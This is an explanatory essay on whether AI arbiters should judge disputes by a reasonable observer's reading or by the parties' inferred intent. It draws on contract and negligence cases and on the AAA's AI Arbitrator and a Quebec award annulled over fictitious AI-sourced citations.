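# Should AI arbiters judge conduct by objective observer standards or by inferred intent

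## The two standards and what AI arbiters do today

People in a dispute often agree on what was said and done but disagree about what it amounted to. An arbiter can judge the conduct by how a reasonable observer would have understood it, or by what the person actually meant, knew or believed. Legal systems use both standards. Contract and negligence law mostly use the observer standard, while serious crimes usually depend on the accused person's state of mind. Some of the reasons for this are matters of principle, and others are practical, because human judges cannot see into minds. AI systems now draft decisions in real disputes, and they can read a person's messages far faster than any judge. If they can also infer from those messages what the person meant, some of the old reasons for ignoring intent become weaker, though it is not obvious in advance which ones.

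### Observer, subjective and mixed standards

An arbiter using an observer standard, which lawyers call the objective standard, judges conduct by what a reasonable person in the situation would have understood or done. The reasonable person is an imagined person who is ordinary and careful. An arbiter using a subjective standard judges conduct by what the person actually intended, knew, believed or was able to do.

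Suppose a mechanic quotes a customer a price for new brakes over the phone. The customer, half listening, thinks the price is for tyres and says "go ahead". He has ordered brakes by the observer standard, because anyone in the mechanic's position would have understood him that way, but not by a subjective standard, because he meant to agree to tyres. The imagined observer is a reasonable person who knows some of the context. If the two men had talked only about tyres all week, that person might understand the same words differently, and many legal arguments are about how much of the situation the reasonable person is assumed to know.

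A mixed standard combines the two in one of two ways. The arbiter may find the person's actual state of mind and then apply an observer standard to it. Self-defence often works like this. If a woman says she hit a man because she thought he was reaching for a knife, the arbiter first decides whether she really thought so, then whether a reasonable person with that belief would have hit him. Alternatively, proven intent may override the observer's reading. If the mechanic kept quiet after realising that the customer meant tyres, the customer's real meaning can override how his words sounded.

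Everyday speech also blurs several states of mind that the law distinguishes. Suppose a woman saws down the hedge between her garden and her neighbour's. Her intent is what she is trying to do, which is get rid of the hedge. Her motive is her reason for wanting it gone, such as spite or a wish for more light in the kitchen. The law usually treats motive separately, so her intent is the same in either case. Her belief is whatever she takes to be true, for instance that the hedge stands on her own land, and she may be wrong. She knows the hedge is her neighbour's only if it is and she has good grounds for thinking so, such as having read the surveyor's plan. Knowing that something will happen also differs from intending it. She may know that the saw will wake the neighbour's baby without trying to wake it. Criminal law grades such states of mind under the name *mens rea*, the state of mind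 a crime requires.

### What makes someone liable, and how anyone proves it

People arguing about these standards often confuse which facts should decide a case with how to establish those facts. The standards differ on which facts matter, but the word "objective" can suggest that they differ on proof, with an objective standard relying on evidence and a subjective one on guesswork or the person's own word. Nobody has direct access to another person's mind, so an arbiter applying a subjective standard also relies on external evidence, such as what the person wrote, what they did next, and what others had told them. The person's own testimony is also evidence, but it comes late and from someone with something to lose. Estimating a state of mind from such evidence is called intent inference.

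The choice of standard changes how the arbiter uses the evidence. Suppose the garage recorded the call. Under the observer standard, the arbiter needs to decide only what "go ahead" would have conveyed to a reasonable mechanic. Under a subjective standard, the ordinary meaning of the words is evidence of what the customer intended, and usually good evidence, since people mostly mean what they seem to mean. But a note the customer scribbled during the call, reading "tyres, £300", could outweigh it. Under the observer standard that note is irrelevant, even if it is genuine, because the mechanic never saw it.

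A better tool for reading minds would therefore improve only proof. It would make a subjective standard easier to apply and more accurate, but it would not show that the customer's private thought should decide who pays for the brakes. That depends on whether the mechanic was entitled to rely on what he heard, and he may well have been, even if a perfect record of the customer's thoughts later turns up. But where the law ignores a state of mind only because courts could never establish it reliably, easy and accurate inference removes the reason for the rule.

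### An open trench

An invented dispute combines several of these problems. A homeowner has hired a contractor for a job that involves digging a trench on her property, and they quarrel. She texts him, "Do what you like, I'm done". He leaves with the trench still open, and a delivery driver falls into it. The contractor then texts the homeowner, "You'll regret this".

Nobody disputes the wording of the texts, their order or the fall. An arbiter has to decide whether the homeowner's text ended the contract, whether the contractor was careless to leave the trench open, and whether his last text was a threat. Both had also discussed the quarrel privately with chatbots, so each may have left a written record of their thinking that the other has never seen.

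### What AI arbiters do now

An AI arbiter is an AI system that decides a dispute between people or drafts the decision, alone or under human review. It needs a standard for judging conduct because it has to rule. An AI mediator, which helps the parties reach their own settlement, can often avoid choosing one. For example, the homeowner and the contractor could agree to split the cost of the unfinished work without anyone ruling on what "I'm done" meant, and either could walk away from the talks.

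The most prominent working example comes from arbitration, in which parties agree to accept the ruling, called an award, of a decision-maker outside the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US arbitration provider, launched the AI Arbitrator, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described as the first from a major arbitral institution. It initially handled two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, it is now also available for documents-only commercial cases. Both sides must opt in; otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

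The parties file position statements with their evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises these, and each party checks the summaries and can correct them. The AI then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the key issues, on which the parties can comment. Next, it analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the analysis and respond to it. Finally, the AI drafts a proposed award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft, so they can contest how it described their case, but can contest its reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning remains in the final award.

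The AAA's own early figures show cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported another AAA estimate, a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would save at least 40% of the time. The two estimates of time saved are hard to reconcile, and neither source measures the quality of the awards.

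The AI arbitrator's limits on the kind of case matter more here than its speed. In October 2025, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answered "Not yet" when asked whether the system suited "complex or subjective cases", and explained that the first cases had no live witnesses or complex factual issues. "Subjective" is probably meant loosely, but disputes over what somebody secretly intended very often involve that person giving evidence and the other side challenging it, and the AAA has kept its system to cases without such testimony. The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which its *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) distinguishes from the AI arbitrator. One party uses the simulator alone to get a simulated decision for planning or settlement talks, and the result binds nobody, so it is neither an arbiter nor a mediator.

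### Whether an award by AI alone would count

An arbitral award is valuable largely because a court will back it. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, the winner can ask a US court to confirm the award, which gives it the force of a judgment. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, David L. Evans (2026) argues that courts cannot confirm an award under the current Act if AI generated it with no human involved. Evans grants that contract law would hold parties to an agreement to let a machine settle their dispute. But people can also agree to abide by a coin flip or an oracle, and the result would not be an arbitral award under the Act.

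The argument rests mainly on the Act's wording. Congress did not define "arbitrator". The Supreme Court gives undefined words the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed the law, and in 1925, Evans says, the word meant a human decision-maker. Section 10 of the Act lists the grounds on which a court may throw an award out, and some of them, such as corruption and partiality, seem to presuppose a person. Evans also cites *Hall Street v. Mattel*, in which the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to those grounds by contract, and reasons that they therefore cannot broaden the meaning of "arbitrator" either.

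Imre Szalai, a law professor, reads the Act the opposite way. Merchants' organisations drafted it to get quick commercial rulings, and he thinks its idea of arbitration is flexible enough to let parties choose an AI. Evans replies that a law's general purpose does not allow courts to replace the mechanism Congress chose.

*Hall Street* seems the weakest part of Evans's argument, since a ruling about grounds of review has little bearing on who may sit as arbitrator. The point about 1925 usage is better, but people then had only human arbitrators to apply the word to, which does not prove that being human was part of its meaning. The Section 10 argument is harder to answer, because a court would be confirming awards that it had no settled way of reviewing. One could reply that a biased algorithm is "partial" in the way that matters to the losing side. Evans considers this kind of reply and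 calls the analogy behind it "seductive".

No U.S. ruling has settled whether AI can decide arbitrations. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case, but a federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act basically tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms, but that enforceability is questionable if no human signs off. In January 2026, the California Senate passed a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and sent it to the Assembly. French law is clearer because its code of civil procedure allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators.

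The AAA's system sits outside Evans's argument, because a human arbitrator issues every award. That leaves open how much the human has to do.

### The award that a Quebec court set aside

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award issued in a human arbitrator's name over its AI-generated reasoning. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported case of its kind. A care provider and its association had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. The sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement arrived long after a 90-day deadline. Every authority he cited for his own reasoning was fictitious: a scholarly article,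 three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award.

Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside on April 22, 2026, finding that the arbitrator had departed from the agreed procedure by delegating his authority. A mistake of law would not have been enough, since Quebec courts do not review the merits of an award. The parties had chosen a particular person to decide, and writing the reasons is part of deciding, because judges often discover that a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. An arbitrator may use research assistants, clerks or a reliable AI tool so long as he remains responsible for the reasons. Sheehan also said that awards with bad citations or some AI drafting need not all be set aside, but the invented cases were central here.

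Sheehan's judgment also includes a warning about AI that applies to both standards. He doubted that programs following a fixed logic towards a predetermined result could weigh community values and the personal characteristics of the parties, as judicial decisions sometimes must. His description fits older rule-based software better than the language models now in use, and whether those models can weigh either has to be tested.

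The case also illustrates the difference between what decides liability and how it is proved. The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan answered that the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, applied, and inferred the delegation from the award itself. Jeanniot has since said, in an account Mayer Brown reports from the trade publication *Global Arbitration Review*, that he wrote the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool for extra authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". If that is true, Sheehan's inference about how the award was written was at least partly wrong. The error might not have changed the outcome, because Jeanniot admits that he never checked the references, and Sheehan explained the seriousness of the breach by what a party could reasonably believe, which was that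 a more thorough check would have made the arbitrator think again. Sheehan made no finding about what Jeanniot had meant to do.

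## How contract law judges agreement by outward signs

Courts usually decide whether two people made a contract without determining what either privately meant. Courts in common-law countries follow the objective theory of contract, which holds people to whatever a reasonable recipient would take their words and actions to promise. A customer who says "go ahead" while thinking of tyres has therefore ordered brakes if a reasonable listener would take him to mean brakes.

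Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the theory its best-known American statement in an 1897 lecture. He said that a contract depends on the agreement of "two sets of external signs" and not of two minds. The parties must have said the same thing, whether or not they meant the same thing. He had argued much the same in his book *The Common Law* (1881). *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law* examines his twenty years on Massachusetts's highest court, where he had the chance to apply the theory.

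Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge in New York, put the point more starkly in *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank* (1911), a dispute over a bank's loan to a stockbroking firm that then failed. He wrote that a contract has "nothing to do with the personal or individual intent of the parties". It is an obligation that the law attaches to certain acts, usually words, which ordinarily go with a known intent. Hand would have held a man to the usual sense of his words even if "twenty bishops" proved that he had meant something else, unless there was a mutual mistake or something similar. His rule therefore applied even if the court knew for certain what the man had meant.

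*Contract as Agreement* points out that lawyers still quote Hand's line about the bishops nearly a century after he wrote it. Hand may have been less of a purist than the quotation suggests. According to *Learned Hand and the Objective Theory of Contract Interpretation*, his reputation as a "pure objectivist" comes from three opinions and conflicts with his interest in legislators' intent when he read statutes.

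### Two jokes and a thumbs-up

In December 1952, W. O. Lucy brought whiskey to A. H. Zehmer's restaurant in Virginia and asked whether Zehmer would sell his farm for $50,000. Zehmer had bought it for $11,000 more than ten years before. After a long argument about whether Lucy had the money, Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. He later testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and was bluffing to make Lucy admit that he could not pay. He had told his wife it was a joke, but whispered so that Lucy would not hear. Lucy sued for the farm and lost in the trial court.

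Virginia's highest court reversed that decision and ordered the sale to go ahead. Buchanan (1954), in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, listed the outward signs of a serious deal. The men had discussed it for at least forty minutes, Zehmer had rewritten the first draft so that his wife would sign too, and the final version let Lucy check the title. Buchanan thought the evidence showed that Zehmer was serious, but said the contract would have bound him even if he had been secretly joking, because Lucy reasonably believed the sale was serious. Buchanan did accept, quoting the first *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, that a person's private meaning matters when the other party knows of it.

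PepsiCo, by contrast, joked openly. In the mid-1990s the company let customers exchange points from Pepsi packages for merchandise. Its television commercial offered a T-shirt for 75 points and a leather jacket for 1,450, then showed a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet beside his school's bicycle rack, with a caption listing the jet at 7,000,000 points. John Leonard discovered that customers could buy extra points for ten cents each. He raised about $700,000 and ordered the jet, which cost roughly $23 million. PepsiCo returned his cheque with coupons for free drinks, and the dispute went to court.

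In *Leonard v. PepsiCo, Inc.*, Wood (1999) asked what an objective, reasonable person would have understood the commercial to convey, and dismissed Leonard's claim without a trial. The commercial showed a boy flying a jet without a helmet and remarking that it "sure beats the bus". She reasoned that no school would make room for the jet and that a fighter plane for $700,000 was too good to be true. She also found that an advertisement is not normally an offer and that PepsiCo had signed nothing, so Leonard would have lost even if the commercial had seemed serious.

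Her rulings on evidence matter more for an arbiter with access to private records. Leonard wanted to find out how PepsiCo's staff had understood the commercial, and pointed out that the company later raised the price to 700 million points and added "(Just Kidding)". Wood refused to allow this inquiry because it would reveal only the company's subjective intent, which was irrelevant. She also refused to let him look for other viewers who had tried to get a jet, because their belief would not make his more reasonable. This second refusal is harder to defend, since what real viewers understood is surely some evidence of what a reasonable one would. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, which tests AI models on contract interpretation among other things, Arbel (2025) asks how a judge alone in chambers could know what Pepsi's teenage audience would make of the commercial.

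An observer depends even more on context when a sign has several common meanings. In March 2021 Kent Mickleborough, who bought grain for South West Terminal in Saskatchewan, spoke by phone with a farmer, Chris Achter, about flax. He then texted Achter a photo of the front page of a contract for 87 tonnes at C$669.26 a tonne, with the message "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji. His crop failed and he delivered nothing, and by the end of November flax was selling for C$1,614.09 a tonne. The company sued for the difference, C$82,200.21. Achter swore that the emoji meant only that he had received the text. He said he had expected to see the full terms later, including a clause to protect him if hail or drought ruined the crop.

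Keene (2023), in *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd*, asked how Achter's conduct would appear to a reasonable person in Mickleborough's position who knew the background. Three times in 2020, Mickleborough had texted Achter a photographed contract for durum wheat with almost the same request as the one in dispute. Achter had answered "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", and had delivered the grain each time. An informed bystander would take a thumbs-up emoji sent in reply to such a request to mean the same thing, and Keene ruled that what Achter himself thought the emoji meant was irrelevant. But Keene also disbelieved Achter's account and found that he had approved the contract, so the case does not clearly show a court enforcing an outward meaning over a different private one.

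On appeal, all three judges accepted that there was a contract, but they disagreed about whether the emoji also counted as the signature that a Saskatchewan statute required (Leurer and Barrington-Foote, *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd*, 2024). Leurer, writing for the two-judge majority, held that it did, and Barrington-Foote dissented. Leurer added that Keene would have been wrong to treat a thumbs-up as always meaning "I agree". The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal (*Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd*, 2025). The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada*, suggests that the court might have been less confident if the two sides had not dealt with each other before.

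### When actual intent counts

The exception Buchanan quoted has older English roots. In *Smith v. Hughes* (1871) a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer after seeing a sample. He wanted old oats and thought these were old, but they were new. The judges held that the trainer was bound by the contract even if the farmer had noticed his mistake about the oats, since a seller need not correct a buyer's poor judgement of the goods. He would not be bound if the farmer had known that the trainer thought the farmer was *promising* old oats. The jury might have missed this distinction, so the court ordered a new trial.

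Justice Blackburn's statement of the general rule in that case is still the standard one in English law. If someone behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he is agreeing, and the other party contracts with him on that belief, he is bound as if he had meant to agree. The rule therefore protects the other party only if he actually held that belief. *The Objective Theory of Contract* (1974), an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, contrasts it with a stricter theory that judges the exchange as it would look to a "fly on the wall". The two theories give different results when one party knew of the other's mistake or helped to cause it. There is no contract on Blackburn's approach, but there is one on the stricter theory, so a court that wants to release the mistaken party needs a separate ground of fairness.

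Sometimes the outward signs fit two meanings equally well, and a reasonable observer has no basis for choosing between them. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864) the buyers agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the first, and the seller offered them cotton from the second. The court found for the buyers and gave no reasons. Teachers often present the case as two minds failing to meet, but Holmes insisted that the parties had failed to *say* the same thing, because each had used a proper name for a different ship.

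Section 201 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the successor to the summary that Buchanan used, covers all of these situations. If both parties meant the same thing, that meaning governs. If they meant different things and only one of them knew it, the meaning of the party who did not know prevails. The same rule applies if only one of them had reason to know. Otherwise neither party has to accept the other's meaning, even if that leaves them with no agreement.

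Article 8 of the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (United Nations, 1980) has a similar rule. A party's words and conduct have the meaning that party intended if the other party "knew or could not have been unaware" of that intent. Otherwise, they have the meaning a reasonable person of the same kind as the other party would have given them in the same circumstances. Under both tests, the court considers the negotiations, the parties' past practice, trade usage and what the parties did afterwards.

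The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2016), has collected the decisions on Article 8. Courts are supposed to consider actual intent first, and a party who says the other knew his intent must prove it. In one American appeal, a Florida tile dealer had signed an Italian manufacturer's order form, and the manufacturer's own representatives swore they knew the dealer did not mean to accept the terms printed on the back. The appeal court allowed the evidence but expected such cases to be rare, because the two sides seldom agree about what one of them intended. UNCITRAL also reports a decision that Article 8 rules out "in-depth psychological investigations", so parties cannot escape clear terms by claiming intentions they never declared.

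The two texts differ in wording, and "could not have been unaware" is probably harder to prove than "had reason to know". An arbiter applying either would go through roughly these steps:

1. Ask whether the parties meant the same thing. If they did, that meaning governs, even if an outsider would read the words differently.
2. If they meant different things, ask whether one of them knew what the other meant, or could not have missed it. If so, and the other party was unaware of the difference, the unaware party's meaning governs.
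3. If neither knew, ask what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood. That meaning governs.
4. If a reasonable person could have taken the words either way, and neither party had more reason than the other to notice the problem, they have no agreement on that point.

Suppose the homeowner who texted "Do what you like, I'm done" about the trench told her chatbot that evening that she was only done with arguing. Her note alone would do little for her, because the contractor never saw it. But if he had told *his* chatbot that she was obviously just angry and that her text gave him an excuse to abandon a bad job, he would lose at step 2 of this procedure on the two notes together. Evidence of what the speaker privately meant usually can't decide a contract case without evidence that the recipient knew it.

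### If an arbiter could know what people meant

Lawyers defend the observer standard partly because intent is hard to prove, since the one witness who knows it has a stake in the outcome. People's words usually match their intent, so a court that relies on the words will make fewer mistakes than one that searches for the intent behind them, and will spend less. This argument has some historical support. Courts gave up their experiments with a subjective approach when new laws first allowed parties to testify in their own cases, which gave them the chance to swear to intentions they hadn't had at the time.

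If an arbiter could accurately infer private intent after the event, it would no longer depend on the party's word, which would undermine this argument. But the objective theory seems to have a purpose beyond approximating intent. Hand imagined bishops proving what a party privately meant, and Buchanan assumed that Zehmer really was joking, but neither thought that certainty about intent would change the result.

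Buchanan stressed that Lucy had been entitled to believe the sale was genuine, which is the basis of the argument from reliance. Someone who receives an offer or an acceptance has to decide what to do next from what he can see and hear. If he reads it reasonably and acts on it, perhaps by paying a lawyer or turning away another seller, he may lose out when it turns out to mean nothing. The speaker should bear that loss because he chose the words and could have prevented the misunderstanding more easily.

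None of these premises depends on what a court can find out later. Mickleborough needed to know in March 2021 whether he had bought 87 tonnes of flax, so even an infallible account of Achter's thoughts two years later would have come too late to help him. If he had had that account when the emoji arrived, he would have known of any reservation Achter had, and the known-intent exception would have protected Achter. Better inference at the time of the deal therefore changes what a recipient knows or ought to know, but it is no reason to decide cases by undisclosed intent.

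Predictability is a broader concern, because it covers people who have not yet spent anything and people outside the deal. Businesses plan around their contracts, and lenders and later buyers often have only the documents. If a private reservation could undo a contract, these lenders and buyers could not tell from the documents which contracts were sound, and would have to pay for extra assurances or give up some deals. The day after the Zehmers signed, Lucy's brother agreed to take a half interest in the farm. He could not have asked what Zehmer had whispered to his wife, because neither brother knew about it.

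Accurate inference would partly answer this worry by making courts' findings about intent less erratic. Most of the worry would remain, because the outcome would still depend on a fact that only the speaker knew when the parties made the deal. The observer standard is only relatively predictable, though, since Achter and South West Terminal took a dispute over one emoji to the Supreme Court of Canada.

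### The objection from autonomy

A defender of the subjective standard can accept most of this and still object that nobody should have to keep a promise he did not mean to make. On this view, a promise binds because a person chooses to take on the obligation, so a court that enforces an unintended promise imposes a duty on him and treats it as one he chose. Hand partly conceded this when he described a contract as an obligation that the law attaches to people's acts. While courts cannot tell what people meant, they can excuse some of these impositions as unavoidable mistakes, but if they could infer intent accurately, they would be imposing the duty knowingly.

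One answer is that the recipient also has plans, and that people who want to bind themselves need a way to do so that others can trust. This explains fairly well why Zehmer should pay for any trouble he caused, but less clearly why he should lose the farm. Zehmer said he told Lucy it was all talk when Lucy offered him $5 to seal the bargain. Lucy had not yet called his brother or hired a lawyer. Lucy said he heard nothing of the kind until the following Tuesday. If Zehmer was telling the truth, Lucy had lost only a good deal at that point, and the court had to rest its decision more on predictability than on reliance.

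German law offers a compromise. Under sections 119 to 122 of the German Civil Code, a person who was mistaken about what his declaration conveyed can cancel it if he acts promptly, but he must compensate the other party for losses from relying on it. Achter might have escaped the contract this way if he had spoken up in time and a court had believed him. He would still have owed South West Terminal compensation, possibly a large sum if the company could show it had passed up another farmer's flax at the March price. Zehmer would probably have done worse, because he deliberately hid his reservation, and section 116 gives no relief for a reservation the other party did not know about.

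The compromise respects autonomy better than the common-law rule does, and it still protects reliance. But a seller who regrets a bargain when prices rise can pretend to have misunderstood it. To apply the rule, a court has to distinguish that seller from one who made an honest mistake, and the two differ only in what they actually meant. Accurate inference of intent would therefore strengthen the case for letting people out of contracts they entered by mistake, provided they pay for the losses they cause.

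## How negligence law judges care

Negligence law applies an observer standard even to people who, unlike the parties to a contract, have not chosen the words that bind them and may never have dealt with each other, such as two drivers who meet at a crossroads. Someone who carelessly injures another person or damages their property must pay for the harm. Courts decide whether the conduct was careless by comparing it with that of a reasonable person in the same situation. Someone who tried their best was still negligent if their best fell short of ordinary care.

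### The haystack fire

The leading case is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a hayrick near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned and let to tenants. Badly stacked hay can ferment and heat up until it catches fire. People disagreed about whether this rick would, but Menlove received repeated warnings over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He did make an opening through the hay as a sort of chimney, which may have increased the danger. The rick burst into flames, and the fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed both cottages.

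Vaughan sued. The trial judge, Patteson, told the jury that Menlove had to act as cautiously as a prudent man would in his circumstances, and the jury found against him. Menlove's lawyer asked for a new trial. He argued that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, and that if he had, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". The lawyer also argued that ordinary prudence was too uncertain to be a standard, and quoted Patteson himself, who had said in an earlier case that he never understood what it meant to ask what would make a prudent man suspicious.

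The Court of Common Pleas refused a new trial, and one of the judges, Park, saw no reason to alter the verdict except to increase the damages. Chief Justice Tindal said that liability based on each person's judgement would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". Juries had long managed to apply the prudent-man test to people looking after other people's goods, so the judges thought they were applying an existing rule to new facts.

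The case is an odd standard authority, because Menlove probably wasn't doing his best. He had heard the warnings and understood them well enough to make a chimney, and Justice Vaughan thought he was counting on his insurance. A court using a subjective standard could easily have found against him too. Tindal compared differences in people's judgement to differences in the length of their feet, which are easy to measure. His stated worry was that judgement varies so much that a rule based on it would be no rule at all, and that variation would remain even if a court could measure judgement perfectly.

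### Holmes's reasons

Holmes defended the rule in *The Common Law*. One of his reasons was that courts cannot accurately measure a person's "powers and limitations". He found a second reason more satisfactory, which was that people who live in society have to give up some of their individual peculiarities for the general welfare. He imagined a man born hasty and awkward who is always having accidents. The courts of Heaven will no doubt allow for his defects, Holmes wrote, but his slips trouble his neighbours as much as if they came from neglect, so they require him to meet their standard or pay for falling short.

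Holmes also thought that people must be able to know a legal standard in advance. He expected judges and legislators to keep replacing the vague test of prudence with specific rules, such as which side of the road to drive on.

Holmes considered a case in which a man testifies that he carefully worked out what a prudent person would do and then did it, and the jury believes him. Holmes said the court would still tell the jurors to decide whether *they* thought his conduct was prudent. A complete record of the man's reasoning would prove his sincerity but leave the result unchanged. An AI arbiter that could assess people accurately would therefore remove only one of Holmes's reasons for an objective standard, the difficulty of measurement, which he had already ranked below the neighbours' claim to ordinary care.

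### The Hand formula

An arbiter still needs a way to work out how much care is reasonable. Learned Hand, by then an appeal judge, suggested one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). He had to decide who should pay after the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier and sank. The owner's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time.

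Hand compared three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the harm if she did (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, which reduced what the owner could recover.

The open trench shows how the formula works, with invented figures. Suppose an unfenced trench has a 2% chance of injuring someone overnight, and the injury would cost £10,000 on average. The expected harm is 0.02 × £10,000, or £200. A £40 barrier cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to £50. The contractor can prevent £150 of expected harm for £40, so he is careless if he puts up no barrier. Adding a watchman for £120 would prevent at most the remaining £50, so he need not hire one.

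This calculation leaves out the contractor's own opinion of the danger. It uses the probability a reasonable person would have foreseen, and a sincere belief that nobody would visit that evening does not lower that probability. But the arbiter has to estimate it after learning that somebody fell in. In an experiment described in Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of people who did not know about a flood thought a city should pay for a precaution against it, compared with 56.9% of those who did.

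### Whose limitations count

Courts adjust the reasonable person to fit some defendants. *Personalizing Negligence Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2016) surveys the American rules before proposing to change them. Courts compare a child with a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, though a child who drives a car or a powerboat must meet the adult standard. They compare a physically disabled person with a careful person who has the same disability. A deaf man does not have to listen for trains at a level crossing, but a blind pedestrian who uses neither a cane nor a guide dog may be partly at fault for her own injury.

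Special skill raises the standard of care. Doctors have to treat patients as competent doctors would, and courts have also demanded more of architects, engineers and a hockey coach. They are not very consistent, since a Maryland court declined to expect more of a professional racing driver than of anyone else. Below-average skill, knowledge or judgement usually doesn't lower the standard. Most American courts also make no allowance for an adult's mental illness if he injures somebody else, but most do consider it when he is the victim and they have to decide whether he was partly to blame.

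Lawyers have defended treating physical and mental disability differently mainly on grounds of proof. A court can easily check a person's age or eyesight, but it may struggle to tell how far an illness affected his conduct, or whether he is pretending. But as Ben-Shahar and Porat point out, courts already examine the mental development of individual children, and psychiatric diagnosis has improved. Another argument is that liability gives carers a reason to supervise mentally ill people, but this applies more strongly to children, whom the courts excuse anyway.

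A better defence is that people can protect themselves from limitations they can see. Holmes confined his exceptions to distinct defects that everyone can recognise, and the law professor David Seidelson later argued that it would be unfair to make victims bear losses from an impairment they could not have known about. This resembles the argument from reliance in contract law, and it would hold even if diagnosis were perfect, because the victim still could not have learned of the impairment in time. But it does not justify the line that courts have drawn, because passers-by can recognise some mental illness but cannot see that a driver has bad eyesight.

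Other legal systems have different rules on who is liable. Under sections 827 and 829 of the German Civil Code, for example, a person whose mental disturbance prevented them from choosing freely is not normally responsible for the harm they caused, but a court may order them to pay compensation if fairness requires it and they can afford to.

### Hart's objection

In a 1961 essay on criminal punishment, later included in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why it seems unfair to hold people to a standard they cannot meet. He thought that someone who forgets to look may well deserve blame if he was able to remember. Some lawyers disagreed, arguing that a person who fails to think of a danger has not chosen to do wrong, so courts should never punish mere inadvertence. On Hart's view, a court has to establish both that the person took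 less care than a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and that he could have taken that care with the capacities he actually had. If the court skips the second question, it will punish some people for what they could not help.

If Menlove had been unable to understand that hay can catch fire on its own, he would still have failed Tindal's test, but on Hart's reasoning he would not deserve blame.

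One reply is that negligence law mainly compensates victims and does not condemn anyone. A criminal court that acquits a man who could not have done better imposes no loss on anybody else, but if a civil court excuses the man who built the rick, Vaughan has to pay for his own cottages, even though Vaughan could not have done better either. An innocent person bears the loss whichever way the civil court rules, and it does not seem unfair to choose the one who built the rick.

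But if compensation were all that mattered, a careful farmer whose hay caught fire would also have to pay, and negligence law lets him off. Hurd (2016) makes a version of this point in *The Innocence of Negligence*. She argues that negligent people are not blameworthy, so accident law is not really based on fault. In her view, those who want it to redress culpable wrongs should either make courts require real culpability or defend shifting losses to people who caused them innocently.

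The argument from equality better explains why carelessness should matter. Each of us imposes risks on other people and has to put up with theirs, and a common standard sets the same limit for everyone. If the limit moved with the defendant's abilities, a pedestrian would have a weaker right to protection from a clumsy driver than from a good one. Actual law is less equal. Dorfman (2017), in *Negligence and Accommodation*, observes that courts hold defendants to a fixed standard but generally judge victims by their own capacities, so the victim in effect sets the terms of their interaction. This favours the victim over the defendant, and its supporters need a further reason for it, perhaps that the victim is the one who is injured.

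Hart's objection therefore seems stronger against calling an incapable person blameworthy than against making him pay. An arbiter could order compensation and say that the defendant was not to blame, although this may be little comfort to the defendant.

### A standard for each person

Ben-Shahar and Porat, two law professors, would go much further than the existing exceptions by replacing the reasonable person with what they call the "reasonable you", a standard of care that a court sets from information about the particular defendant. Courts already hold doctors to a different standard from other people, but they base it on the average doctor, whereas a fully personalised standard would be based on the individual defendant.

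Their proposal depends on distinguishing skill from riskiness. A skilled person can take a given precaution more cheaply or easily than other people. A risky person is more likely to cause harm even after taking the same precautions, perhaps because of poor eyesight. The following table gives their example of skill, for an accident that would cause $100 of harm. Skilled people spend 50% less than average on each level of care, and unskilled people spend 50% more. Each total is the cost of care plus the expected harm.

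| Level of care | Chance of harm | Total cost, skilled | Total cost, average | Total cost, unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | $25 | $28 | $31 |
| Medium | 10% | $18 | $26 | $34 |
| High | 2% | $15 | $28 | $41 |

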